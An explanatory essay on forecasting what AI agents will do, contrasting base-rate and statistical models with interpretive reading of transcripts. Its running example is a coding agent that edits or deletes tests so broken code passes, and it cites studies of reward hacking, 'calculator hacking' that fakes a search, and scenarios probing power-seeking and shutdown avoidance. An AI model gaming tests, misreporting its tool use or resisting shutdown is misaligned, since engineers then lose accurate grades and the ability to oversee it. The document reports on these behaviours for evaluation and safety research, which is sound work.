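# Forecasting an agent's actions: understanding its behaviour versus modelling its track record

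## Two ways to forecast what an agent will do

Forecasting an agent's actions means estimating how likely a person, an organisation or an AI system is to take a particular action. Parole boards do this when they decide whom to release, and engineers do it when they decide how closely to watch an AI system. There are two main ways to make such a forecast. One is to work out why the agent acts as it does and infer what it will do next. The other is to look up what it did before in similar situations and extrapolate from that.

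A coding agent is a language model that can read files, change them and run commands. Suppose one has a broken program to repair, and its engineers have kept a log of its past runs. Will it fix the code or edit the tests so that the broken code passes?

The engineers have reason to ask, because common benchmarks grade a coding agent by running tests on the files it leaves behind. An agent that can change those files can change its own grade. *Truthgate* (2026), a paper on cheating by coding agents, cites an earlier benchmark on which frontier models often passed tasks that had no legitimate solution, sometimes by modifying the tests. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a score without doing the work the score should measure.

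### Two answers to the question about the tests

A track-record model is a rule or statistical model that forecasts an agent's actions from recorded past actions and features of the situations where they occurred. The simplest is a base rate, which is how often the action occurred in a defined set of past cases. If the agent edited tests in 10 of its last 100 runs, the forecast for the next run is 10%.

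With more data, the engineers can let the forecast vary with the situation. Program size looks like a promising predictor. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, measures the gap between agents' results on tests they can see and tests they cannot. The 90th percentile of that gap grows by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The gap reflects more than test edits, so the engineers would have to check whether the pattern holds for the action they care about. They would also have to decide which agents' past runs to count. *EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three of the proprietary coding agents it examined, but only Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted or modified the test file. A pooled rate of test-file edits would have been too low for Gemini and too high for the other two.

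An interpretive forecast is based on an account of why the agent acts as it does, in terms of its goals, beliefs, character or decision rule. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. To form such an account, the engineers read transcripts, which log the inputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning from each run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on how to reward coding agents, reprints a passage in which an agent recalls an instruction to leave the tests alone and then creates a separate test file. After reading several such passages, an engineer might conclude that this agent obeys explicit instructions, and so forecast perhaps a 2% chance of test edits when the prompt forbids them and a much higher chance when it doesn't. The 10% base rate is the same in both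 cases, and a better track-record model could distinguish them only if somebody had recorded which prompts contained the prohibition.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) makes the general case for reading transcripts, which is that only logs show how and why an agent reached its outcome. This argument is about judging past runs. Whether knowing why an agent acted as it did also improves forecasts of its next run is a separate, empirical question.

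### Kind of data and way of combining it

The two answers above differ in two respects at once. The base rate came from counts, put through a fixed rule. The interpretive forecast came from narrative, weighed up in somebody's head. It is easy to treat these as a package, and the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* set off decades of contests between experts and formulas, took care to separate them. What information goes in is one choice; how it turns into a forecast is another. For the coding agent that gives four possibilities:

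| | A fixed rule combines the data | Judgement combines the data |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and other coded facts | A formula gives the past rate of test edits for this model and this size of program | An engineer looks over a table of past rates and settles on a number |
| Narrative | A language model marks each transcript for signs that the agent was thinking about the grader, and a formula turns the marks into a probability | A person or a language model reads the transcripts and states a probability |

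All four occur with human subjects too. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, point out that a psychologist can put personality test scores into a regression equation or can look at the same profile and form an impression. A case history can be discussed at a team meeting or entered into a table of the kind that some parole boards used. Another of their examples is a scale that Wittman published in 1941 to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Raters scored its 30 variables from the patient's social history and a psychiatric examination. One variable, whether the patient's character was more anal than oral, was highly interpretive, but the scale combined the ratings with fixed numerical weights, so the combination was mechanical.

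Wittman chose those weights by judgement, based on earlier studies, so a fixed rule need not be fitted to outcomes. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reserves the word "actuarial" for the narrower class of rules based on rates of past occurrences. He also notes that Meehl defined the question narrowly, with a short list of possible outcomes and the same data for both sides. Whether an agent will edit the tests is a question that fits that format. What it will do if the tests turn out to be impossible is an open-ended question, and Meehl thought expertise indispensable for those.

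Language models complicate the scheme a little because they are software that can do the expert's job. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each read one run by another model and estimated how often the same final answer would come up if that model ran again on the same problem. This fits best under judgement, since nobody has set the weights or fitted them to known outcomes. A reader is therefore a person or a language model that reads transcripts and forecasts from their meaning, without training on the outcomes. A language model that has been fitted to thousands of transcripts with known outcomes is a trained forecaster, even though it takes in the same text.

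### Interpretations rest on past behaviour as well

Some defenders of interpretation have argued that past frequencies are the wrong kind of evidence about an individual. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from such a home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Allport held that the delinquent's chances depend on the pattern of his own life. Ten years later the epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the same complaint in medicine. He argued that if every patient is unique, clinicians have no basis for choosing a treatment either, because they also rely on what happened to earlier patients, whether two or three or twenty.

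Hill's reply applies to the coding agent with little change. The conclusion that the agent obeys explicit instructions came from transcripts of past runs. An interpretation can draw on other sources, such as the agent's prompt or its developer's account of its training, but confidence that prompts and training work as intended also comes from observing their past effects.

The two methods differ in what they imply about situations that the log does not cover. Suppose the agent has never edited a test in a run whose prompt forbade it. It may be obeying instructions, or it may be avoiding edits that a reviewer would catch. Both explanations fit the log, but they give opposite forecasts for a run that nobody will review. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove more generally that even if an observer may assume that an agent is competent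 and picks the action it judges best, its past behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a new environment. A track-record model has the same problem, because it relies on the new run resembling the old ones in the respects that matter.

### What a fair comparison needs

Grove and Meehl's rules for deciding which comparisons between experts and formulas to count are a good guide for comparing forecasts of AI agents. Both forecasters must face the same cases and answer all of them. Grove and Meehl excluded comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgement while the formula had to predict for everybody, since the clinicians could then skip the hard cases. A reader who is allowed to answer "unclear" about a transcript has the same unfair advantage.

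The two sides should also have equal information or, failing that, one side's information should be a subset of the other's, so that the direction of the bias is known. In most of the studies that Grove and Meehl accepted, the clinician had everything the formula had and more. The extra facts might then explain a win for the clinician, but not a loss. Comparisons on agent logs tend to be similar, because the reader sees the full transcript and the formula gets only a few columns of a spreadsheet. If the reader wins, the obvious next step is to code some of what the reader saw and add it to the formula. Language-model readers raise a further problem, because their training data may have included descriptions of the agent or the benchmark, and that knowledge is hard to remove or to give to the formula.

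Forecasts have to come before the outcome, and whoever judges the outcome should not have a stake in the forecast. In Wittman's study, the psychiatric staff made the prognoses and a staff meeting later assessed the results. Grove and Meehl suspect that this made the psychiatrists' forecasts look better than they were. An agent's log can also reveal the outcome, because a transcript of the full session contains the test edit, if there was one, and a reader who sees it can detect the edit without forecasting it. The reader should get only earlier runs, or the current run cut off before the agent could make the edit. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, asked language models to read the logs of their own finished runs and forecast scores that the logs did not contain. It also fixed its analysis plan before any forecast was examined.

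A formula tuned to a set of cases will partly fit chance features of those cases, so only its results on new cases measure how well it forecasts. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces an example from the book in which a crude index built from case readers' ratings correlated 0.62 with the outcome in the cases used to build it, and 0.52 in 47 new ones. The same problem can arise when a language model reads the cases, since a researcher who tries ten prompts and keeps the one that did best on the test cases has fitted the prompt to those cases.

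Finally, the comparison needs a base rate as its baseline. If an agent edits tests in 10% of runs, a forecaster who always answers "no edit" is right 90% of the time but doesn't help engineers tell which runs will include an edit. The base rate must come from cases outside the test set, because no forecaster could know the test set's true rate in advance.

### Scoring the forecasts

Most of the comparisons worth having ask for probabilities, and the usual way to score those is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. Write $p_i$ for the probability given to run $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the action occurred and 0 if it didn't. Then over $N$ runs

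$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25.

Recht uses this score to explain why base rates are so hard to beat. Suppose a group of runs look identical to the forecaster, and a fraction $q$ of them end in a test edit. Giving every run the probability $p$ produces an average score of $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which is smallest when $p = q$. So the group's rate is the best possible forecast, and it scores $q(1-q)$. Recht concludes that once everyone agrees to score forecasts by averages, statistical rules win "almost by definition". This seems right, but the forecaster still has to estimate $q$ from past runs, and $q$ depends on how finely the data divide the runs. For example, a reader who notices a predictive detail in a transcript can place that run in a smaller group with a different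 rate.

*rTaste* (2026) reports scores for language-model agents that designed research experiments and forecast whether certain events would occur in them. These forecasts were about results, not an agent's actions. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a base rate taken from experiments built on other papers. The averaged forecasts of six language-model judges, which were given far less material, scored 0.179.

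The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, which are worth measuring separately. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of all the runs given an 80% chance of a test edit, about 80% should end in one. Discrimination is how well the forecasts rank the runs where the action occurred above the runs where it didn't. The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen run with a test edit had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen run without one, with a tie counting as half. A forecaster who cannot rank the runs at all gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1.

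Calibration can fail in either direction. In *rTaste*, GPT-6 Astra and three other models gave probabilities that were higher than the rates at which the forecast events occurred, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 gave probabilities that were too low. In *OWE-Bench*, where models forecast scores rather than probabilities, every model overestimated the scores of its own work, by 13 to 40 points on average.

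Suppose the coding agent does 100 more runs and edits the tests in 10 of them. The track-record model assigns each run a 10% chance of test edits. It is off by 0.9 in the 10 runs with edits and by 0.1 in the other 90, so its Brier score is (10 × 0.81 + 90 × 0.01) / 100 = 0.09. A reader goes through the same runs, finds 20 alarming, and gives those an 80% chance of test edits and the rest a 5% chance.

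| Reader's forecast | Runs | With a test edit | Without | Sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 15 | 5 × 0.04 + 15 × 0.64 = 9.8 |
| 5% | 80 | 5 | 75 | 5 × 0.9025 + 75 × 0.0025 = 4.7 |

The squared gaps add up to 14.5, for a Brier score of 0.145, which is much worse than the constant forecast's 0.09. But the reader ranks the runs better than the constant forecast does. Pairing each run that has an edit with each run that has none gives 10 × 90 = 900 pairs. The reader ranks the run with the edit higher in 375 pairs, lower in 75, and equal in 450. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (375 + 225) / 900, or about 0.67. The constant forecast ties every pair, so its AUC is 0.5.

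The reader's Brier score is poor almost entirely because they forecast 80% for a group in which the true rate was 25%. Replacing the 80% with 25% and the 5% with 6.25%, the rates that occurred in the two groups, lowers the Brier score to 0.084, slightly better than the base rate, and leaves the AUC unchanged. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the correction uses the outcomes of the same runs it is scored on. In practice, the engineers would have to learn the correction from earlier runs that the reader had also forecast.

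In the meantime, the base rate is better for estimating how many test edits to expect, because it gives the correct 10 while the reader's numbers imply 20. The reader is more useful if they have time to inspect only 20 of the 100 runs, because the 20 it rates as alarming will contain 5 of the 10 edits, compared with an average of 2 in 20 runs picked at random.

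## Forecasting from the record of past actions

Computing a base rate takes one division, but the forecaster first has to decide what counts as the action, which past runs to include and how far to trust a small sample. To build a full track-record model, the forecaster makes those decisions in order, adds features of the situation if there is enough data, and then tests the model on later runs.

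Suppose the engineers have just adopted a new coding agent and have logs of only 40 runs. They first define the action so that any two people checking a run would agree on whether it occurred. They choose "changed or deleted a file in the test folder", which a script can detect, because "cheating" is too vague. Next they choose a reference class, the set of past cases they will use to calculate the rate. Here it is this agent's own runs on repair tasks. They find test edits in 6 of the 40 runs, or 15%.

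### Correcting for a small sample

Six edits in 40 runs are weak evidence for a rate of 15%, because an agent with a true rate of 8% would produce six or more about one time in ten. The engineers can improve their estimate by also using the records of comparable agents. Suppose those agents edit tests in 5% of runs on average, and their individual rates have a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points. A Beta(2, 38) distribution matches this average and spread. A Beta distribution assigns probabilities to the possible values of a rate, and its mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two, in this case 2/40.

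Updating a Beta distribution takes only addition: runs with an edit add to the first number and runs without one add to the second. Starting from Beta($a$, $b$), after $k$ edits in $n$ runs, the forecast for the next run is

$$\hat p = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = \frac{2+6}{2+38+40} = \frac{8}{80} = 10\%.$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls the agent's rate toward the group's. The group's record counts as 40 runs (2 + 38), so it gets the same weight as the agent's own 40. If the agent had edited tests in 60 of 400 runs, the same correction would move the estimate only from 15% to 14.1%.

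How far to pull an agent's rate toward the average of comparable agents depends on how similar those agents are to one another. If some of them almost never edit tests and others do so in a fifth of their runs, Beta(0.5, 9.5) may describe them better. Its mean is still 5%, but the forecast becomes 6.5/50, or 13%. Shrinkage can also make the forecast less accurate when the agent really is unusual. In *EvilGenie*, pulling Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate toward those of the other two proprietary agents would probably have had this effect.

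### Adding features and pooling across agents

The standard tool for adding features of the situation is logistic regression, which sums their effects on the log of the odds. For run $i$ by agent $j$,

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \beta_2 x_{i2}.$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability of a test edit, and $\alpha_j$ is the agent's baseline. The variable $x_{i1}$ is 1 if the prompt forbids test edits and 0 otherwise, and $x_{i2}$ is the number of tenfold increases from 1,000 lines to the program's length. A fitting algorithm finds the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose it returns $\alpha_j = -2.2$, $\beta_1 = -1.6$ and $\beta_2 = 0.7$. For a 1,000-line program, the forecast is 10% without a prohibition and about 2% with one. For a 10,000-line program without a prohibition, it is about 18%.

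Forty runs with six edits are too few to estimate this model's three coefficients for one agent alone, and giving all agents the same $\alpha$ would ignore the differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that treats the agents' starting levels as draws from a common distribution, $\alpha_j \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2)$, and estimates $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from all the agents at once. The data determine the amount of shrinkage, because if the agents are alike, $\sigma$ is small and the model pulls each $\alpha_j$ strongly toward $\mu$. An agent with no record gets a forecast based on $\mu$. The new agent's forecast also uses the estimate of $\beta_1$ from agents with thousands of runs, on the assumption that a prohibition affects all agents in about the same way.

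### Testing on later cases

The engineers should then freeze the model and score its forecasts of runs that happen afterwards. Testing it on a random share of old runs is quicker but easy to get wrong, since two runs of the same task can end up in both the training and test sets. *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) avoids this by keeping all attempts at a task in the same set, even those by different models.

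Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a large test of this kind at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A language model with fixed instructions then labelled the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers used the unreleased model's rate of each kind as a forecast of its rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they froze the forecasts before looking at the actual rates. They compared the forecasts with a simple track-record model, which assumed that each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

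The simple model did well. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the agent uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments, which they think better engineering could reduce.

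### Why equal weights do nearly as well

Fitting coefficients often matters less than it seems to. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared regression with a cruder method that puts every predictor on the same scale, gives each the correct sign and adds them up. The figures below are correlations between the predictions and the actual outcomes.

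| What the models predicted | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases | Fitted weights, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients, from 11 test scores | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students, from 10 measures | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students, from 3 measures | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

For the students' grades, the correlation for regression falls from 0.69 on the cases used to fit its weights to 0.57 on new ones. Equal weights, which need no fitting, reach 0.60. Dawes says regression needs 15 or 20 cases per predictor to match equal weights. The grades study had nine per predictor, while the study of patients, where regression was clearly better, had 78.

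Equal weights lose so little accuracy because the ranking of cases hardly changes with the exact weights, which Dawes calls a "flat maximum". For example, if two predictors, $X$ and $Y$, are uncorrelated and have the same spread, the scores $X + 2Y$ and $2X + Y$ correlate at 0.80, even though each gives double weight to a different predictor. Giving a predictor the wrong sign reduces accuracy far more than misjudging the size of its weight.

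For the coding agent, the engineers might give a run one point if the prompt doesn't forbid test edits, one if the program is large, and one if the tests have already failed several times. Dawes's correlations measure something closer to discrimination than calibration, so the engineers would still need the past rate of test edits at each score to get a probability. They would also have to think of the three features themselves. Dawes argues that experts are good at choosing and coding predictors but bad at combining them. If so, even a very mechanical track-record model starts with someone using their understanding of the agent to choose its features.

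### Forecasting success from the demands of a task

Researchers have built more elaborate track-record models for AI systems, mostly to forecast whether a system will succeed at a task. They call such a model an assessor. *Beyond the high score* (2025) defines an assessor as a model that takes descriptions of a system and a task and returns the probability of each possible score.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe tasks by what they demand. They wrote 18 scales, covering abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and complications such as the sheer volume of work. GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, with levels running from 0 to "5 or above". A 19th number records how hard it is to guess the answer. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions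 and, for each model and scale, fitted a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success at demand level } d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,s(d-\theta)}}.$$

The ability $\theta$ is the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, and $s$ sets how steeply success falls off. A question at level $d$ counted only if none of its other demands exceeded $d$, so that those demands would not distort the curve. A model with ability 2 on some scale will probably fail a question at level 4 on that scale, however strong it is on others.

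To make the forecasts, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict one model's probability of success from a question's 19 numbers. They compared it with a forest that used word embeddings (numerical summaries of the question's wording) and with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model fine-tuned on the questions and outcomes. The table gives the AUC, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the accurate ones.

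| Input to the trained forecaster | Held-out questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Full question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Word embeddings | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

The forest with demand ratings was also well calibrated. The average gap between its probabilities and the observed success rates was 0.01 on held-out questions and 0.04 on new benchmarks, compared with 0.04 and 0.12 for Llama. Using a model's overall accuracy as the forecast for every question always gives an AUC of 0.5.

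In Meehl's scheme, these ratings are a case where a judge codes the meaning of the material and a fixed rule combines the codes. The codes carried over to unfamiliar benchmarks better than raw text did, which supports using meaningful features but not letting a reader make the final forecast. Still, the AUC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 to 0.71 on new benchmarks, and few of the questions required a model to act as an agent. An assessor trained on success can estimate whether the coding agent will repair the program, but not whether it will edit the tests. Forecasting test edits would require outcomes labelled for them and probably new scales for the temptations in a task. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the scales to propensities of this kind.

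Work from 2026 has moved on to agents. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) starts from item response theory, a method from educational testing that in its simplest form sets the log odds of success equal to the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. The classic version needs past results for every agent and every task. *Agent psychometrics* replaces the task's identity with features that language models extract from the problem statement, code, tests and solution. It also describes each agent by its language model and its scaffold, the software through which the model acts. Because some features come from the solution, the method helps benchmark designers, who already have one, more than engineers with a new bug. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies a similar idea on a larger scale. It estimates the difficulty of 5,230 tasks from the results of 497 agent configurations,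 then trains a predictor of difficulty on information available before any run.

### Actions nobody has seen yet

Suppose the agent had edited no tests at all in its 40 runs. The raw rate would be 0%, which is plainly too confident. If the true rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no edits in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

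By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate after zero events in $n$ runs is about $3/n$, or 7.5% for 40 runs. The forecast with the Beta(2, 38) prior would be 2/80, or 2.5%, and both edits in the numerator come from other agents.

Even a low upper bound on the failure rate allows many failures when a chatbot is widely used. A model with zero failures in a million test prompts could still fail 3 times per million, or 30,000 times in ten billion prompts. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

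Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get around this by measuring near misses. A prompt that elicits a refusal today might elicit dangerous instructions once in 10,000 tries, and that probability contains information even if no failure occurs. Their method has four steps:

1. Sample $m$ prompts and estimate, for each, the probability $p$ that the model's reply shows the behaviour. This can come from the model's own probabilities for each word or from sampling many replies.
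2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the fraction of prompts that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$, and convert it back into a probability.

The line implies that each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies $-\log p$ by a constant. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a $10^{-6}$ chance of eliciting the behaviour and the worst in 1,000 has a $10^{-4}$ chance. Then $-\log_{10} p$ has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%.

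Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

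A second experiment is closer to forecasting an agent's actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under various system prompts, chose between two options in scenarios about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The forecast of its highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 0.05 on average. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the small sample had raised that probability above 0.5, the error was 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline. These were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it isn't limited to set options.

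The extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that the small sample contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one dangerous kind is too rare to appear in the sample, the line describes only the others. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines both assumptions. Schwarzer and Niekum found that, on real user prompts marked as toxic, the method underestimated the highest probability of a reply opening with an offensive word for all eleven models they tested. They also show that the usual way of fitting the line tends to overestimate when both assumptions hold, which may be why Jones and colleagues saw relatively few underestimates.

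One remedy keeps the forecasting method but fine-tunes the agent so that a line through its small-sample scores predicts its worst scores on a larger set. This cut the squared error by a factor of 14 in a simple grid-world game and about 60 in a game where a language model must guard a password. Only developers who can retrain the agent can use this approach.

### Competing reference classes

The coding agent belongs to many reference classes. It may have edited tests in 15% of all its runs, in 1 of 12 since its last update, and in none of the 5 where the prompt forbade it, while agents in general did so in 30% of runs on this program. These rates can all be correct. The runs in a narrower class are more like the next run, but there are fewer of them, and no formula determines the best balance in advance. Partial pooling can combine the rates from recorded classes, and scoring the forecasts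 on later runs can show which combination works best.

The right class also depends on what the forecast is for. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor of success on coding tasks reached an AUC of 0.841 using only fixed properties of each task, which is within the range of systems that watch the agent work. Such a predictor is useful for deciding which tasks to assign, but it gives every attempt at the same task the same forecast, so engineers with five attempts in progress couldn't use it to decide which one to stop. A forecaster trained on transcripts may likewise score highly mostly by recognising hard tasks.

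The age of the runs also matters. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but the finding suggests that last month's runs may be a better reference class than the whole history.

### Dependent runs

Both the Beta correction and the rule of three treat runs as independent. Suppose the 40 runs were really 8 tasks attempted 5 times each. If a task with a badly written test tempts the agent once, it will probably tempt it again, so the repeats add less information than new tasks would. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between outcomes on the same task, the effective number of runs is roughly

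$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 40 runs count as about 13 independent runs. The 15% rate then becomes 2 edits in 13 runs, and shrinkage gives about 7.5% rather than 10%. If there had been no edits, the upper limit would be about 20% rather than about 7%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) handles the problem by giving each task its own success probability, estimating it from repeated attempts, and then averaging over tasks.

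Dependence can also make a test look better than it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) forecasts the riskiest prompts in one part of a dataset from another part, using 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. It splits the 7,725 prompts at random, which will usually put paraphrases of the same request on both sides, so the test gives little evidence about requests of a new kind.

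### Labels that hide different acts

Suppose that in four of its six edits the agent corrected a test that was wrong, and in the other two it deleted a test that its code had failed. The script counts all six as the same action. If the engineers start checking the tests before each run, the corrections will mostly disappear but the deletions may not, and the 10% forecast doesn't account for this difference. Labelling the two kinds of edit separately helps, but it leaves only two deletions in 40 runs to forecast from, and the comparable agents' records need the same relabelling before they can supply a prior.

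A label can also be too narrow. In most of their misuse experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific sentence of instructions, because that takes little compute. A reply that gave the same instructions in a different order didn't count. In smaller-scale tests, they sampled full replies and searched for a keyword instead, and the forecasts remained accurate.

Calculator hacking had no label until it appeared with GPT-5.1, so no count from earlier models could have included it. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. The audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had yet defined, and such a search is needed before anyone can start counting them.

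## Forecasting from attributed goals, beliefs and character

People can sometimes use an agent's goals to forecast an action that is missing from its track record. Suppose the engineers discover a bug in their grading software that lets an agent pass without running any tests, and no past run has exploited it. If they believe the coding agent is trying to maximise its test score, they will expect the agent to use the bug once it finds it.

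### Dennett's three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. One, the physical stance, uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook uses a simple version of it to predict what will happen to a pot left on the burner. For the coding agent, it would mean tracing the electrical states of the computer chips, which is infeasible in practice.

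The design stance assumes that a system will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction fails if the clock is filled with liquid helium, and the observer then has to use physics instead. Engineers take the design stance toward the coding agent when they read its scaffold. If the scaffold makes the test folder read-only and works properly, they can forecast that no run will change a test, whatever the agent is trying to do.

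An observer taking the intentional stance works out which beliefs a rational agent ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose. The observer then predicts that the agent will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Dennett's rule is to attribute belief in every truth that is relevant to the agent's interests and that its experience has made available. For example, the observer would assume that a coding agent that has opened the test file has true beliefs about its contents. To attribute a false belief, the observer needs a specific explanation of how the agent came to hold it, such as a misleading comment in the code. The observer starts by assuming the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate if the evidence contradicts it.

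These forecasts are usually coarse. A chess position may allow dozens of legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so the intentional stance narrows the options without identifying the exact move. Dennett says the same of stock traders. An observer can't forecast a trader's exact orders but may be confident that she won't buy utilities today.

Dennett also claims that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts. An obvious objection is that the strategy also works on furniture. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett answers that this attribution adds no predictive power, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Similarly, attributing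 a goal to the coding agent is useful if it improves forecasts of something other than the behaviour it was inferred from. If engineers see test edits in 10% of runs and conclude that the agent "sometimes wants to edit tests", they have only restated the base rate.

### Applying a theory or running a simulation

Philosophers disagree about how people use someone's beliefs and desires to predict what that person will do. Kristin Andrews compares the main accounts in *Do Apes Read Minds?* (2012). According to the "theory theory", people know general laws about how minds work and infer the action by applying the relevant law to the other person's beliefs, desires and circumstances. According to simulation theory, people imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, adjust for known differences, and use their own decision-making to reach a prediction.

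Suppose the coding agent has failed the same test five times and has almost used up its budget. An engineer applying a theory might reason that agents trained to pass tests look for shortcuts when honest attempts fail. One who simulates the agent mentally would imagine what they would do in its position with a few minutes left.

Simulation needs no explicit law, but it depends on the observer and the agent deciding in similar ways. Fear of being caught by a colleague might stop the engineer from deleting a test, but the agent may have no equivalent. The engineer can adjust for this difference only if they know about it. A theory avoids this problem but needs laws that hold for AI systems, and laws that people have learned from one another may not.

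### How much everyday prediction uses goals

Andrews thinks both accounts overrate beliefs and desires. In one textbook example, we predict that Mary will miss a faculty meeting because she believes Fred will be there and can't stand him. But Mary may go because she wants to do her job well or has a tenure review coming up. Her dislike of Fred would help explain her absence afterwards, but it's a weak basis for forecasting it. Andrews would rather know whether Mary said she was staying away, or whether she has always skipped meetings that Fred attends. In another of her examples, Curt wants a delicious cone and likes ten of the fifteen flavours in an ice cream shop, which rules out five. If he orders pistachio 80% of the time, we can make a much more specific forecast from his record.

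Andrews also argues that people can often predict actions without attributing beliefs and desires. In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner's husband calls to say that he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle. Dennett attributes this prediction to the intentional stance. Andrews replies that the rule "people generally do what they say they are going to do" gives the same forecast. Similarly, she expects a bank teller to hand over her $100, just as she expects a cash machine to, because both have nearly always done so and it's their function.

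People also forecast from character. In an earlier paper, *It's in your nature* (2008), Andrews argues that traits aren't shorthand for beliefs and desires. Her book describes a therapy that teaches children with autism to label a smiling person as happy and to expect the behaviour that goes with the label. They learn to predict this behaviour without coming to understand beliefs and desires.

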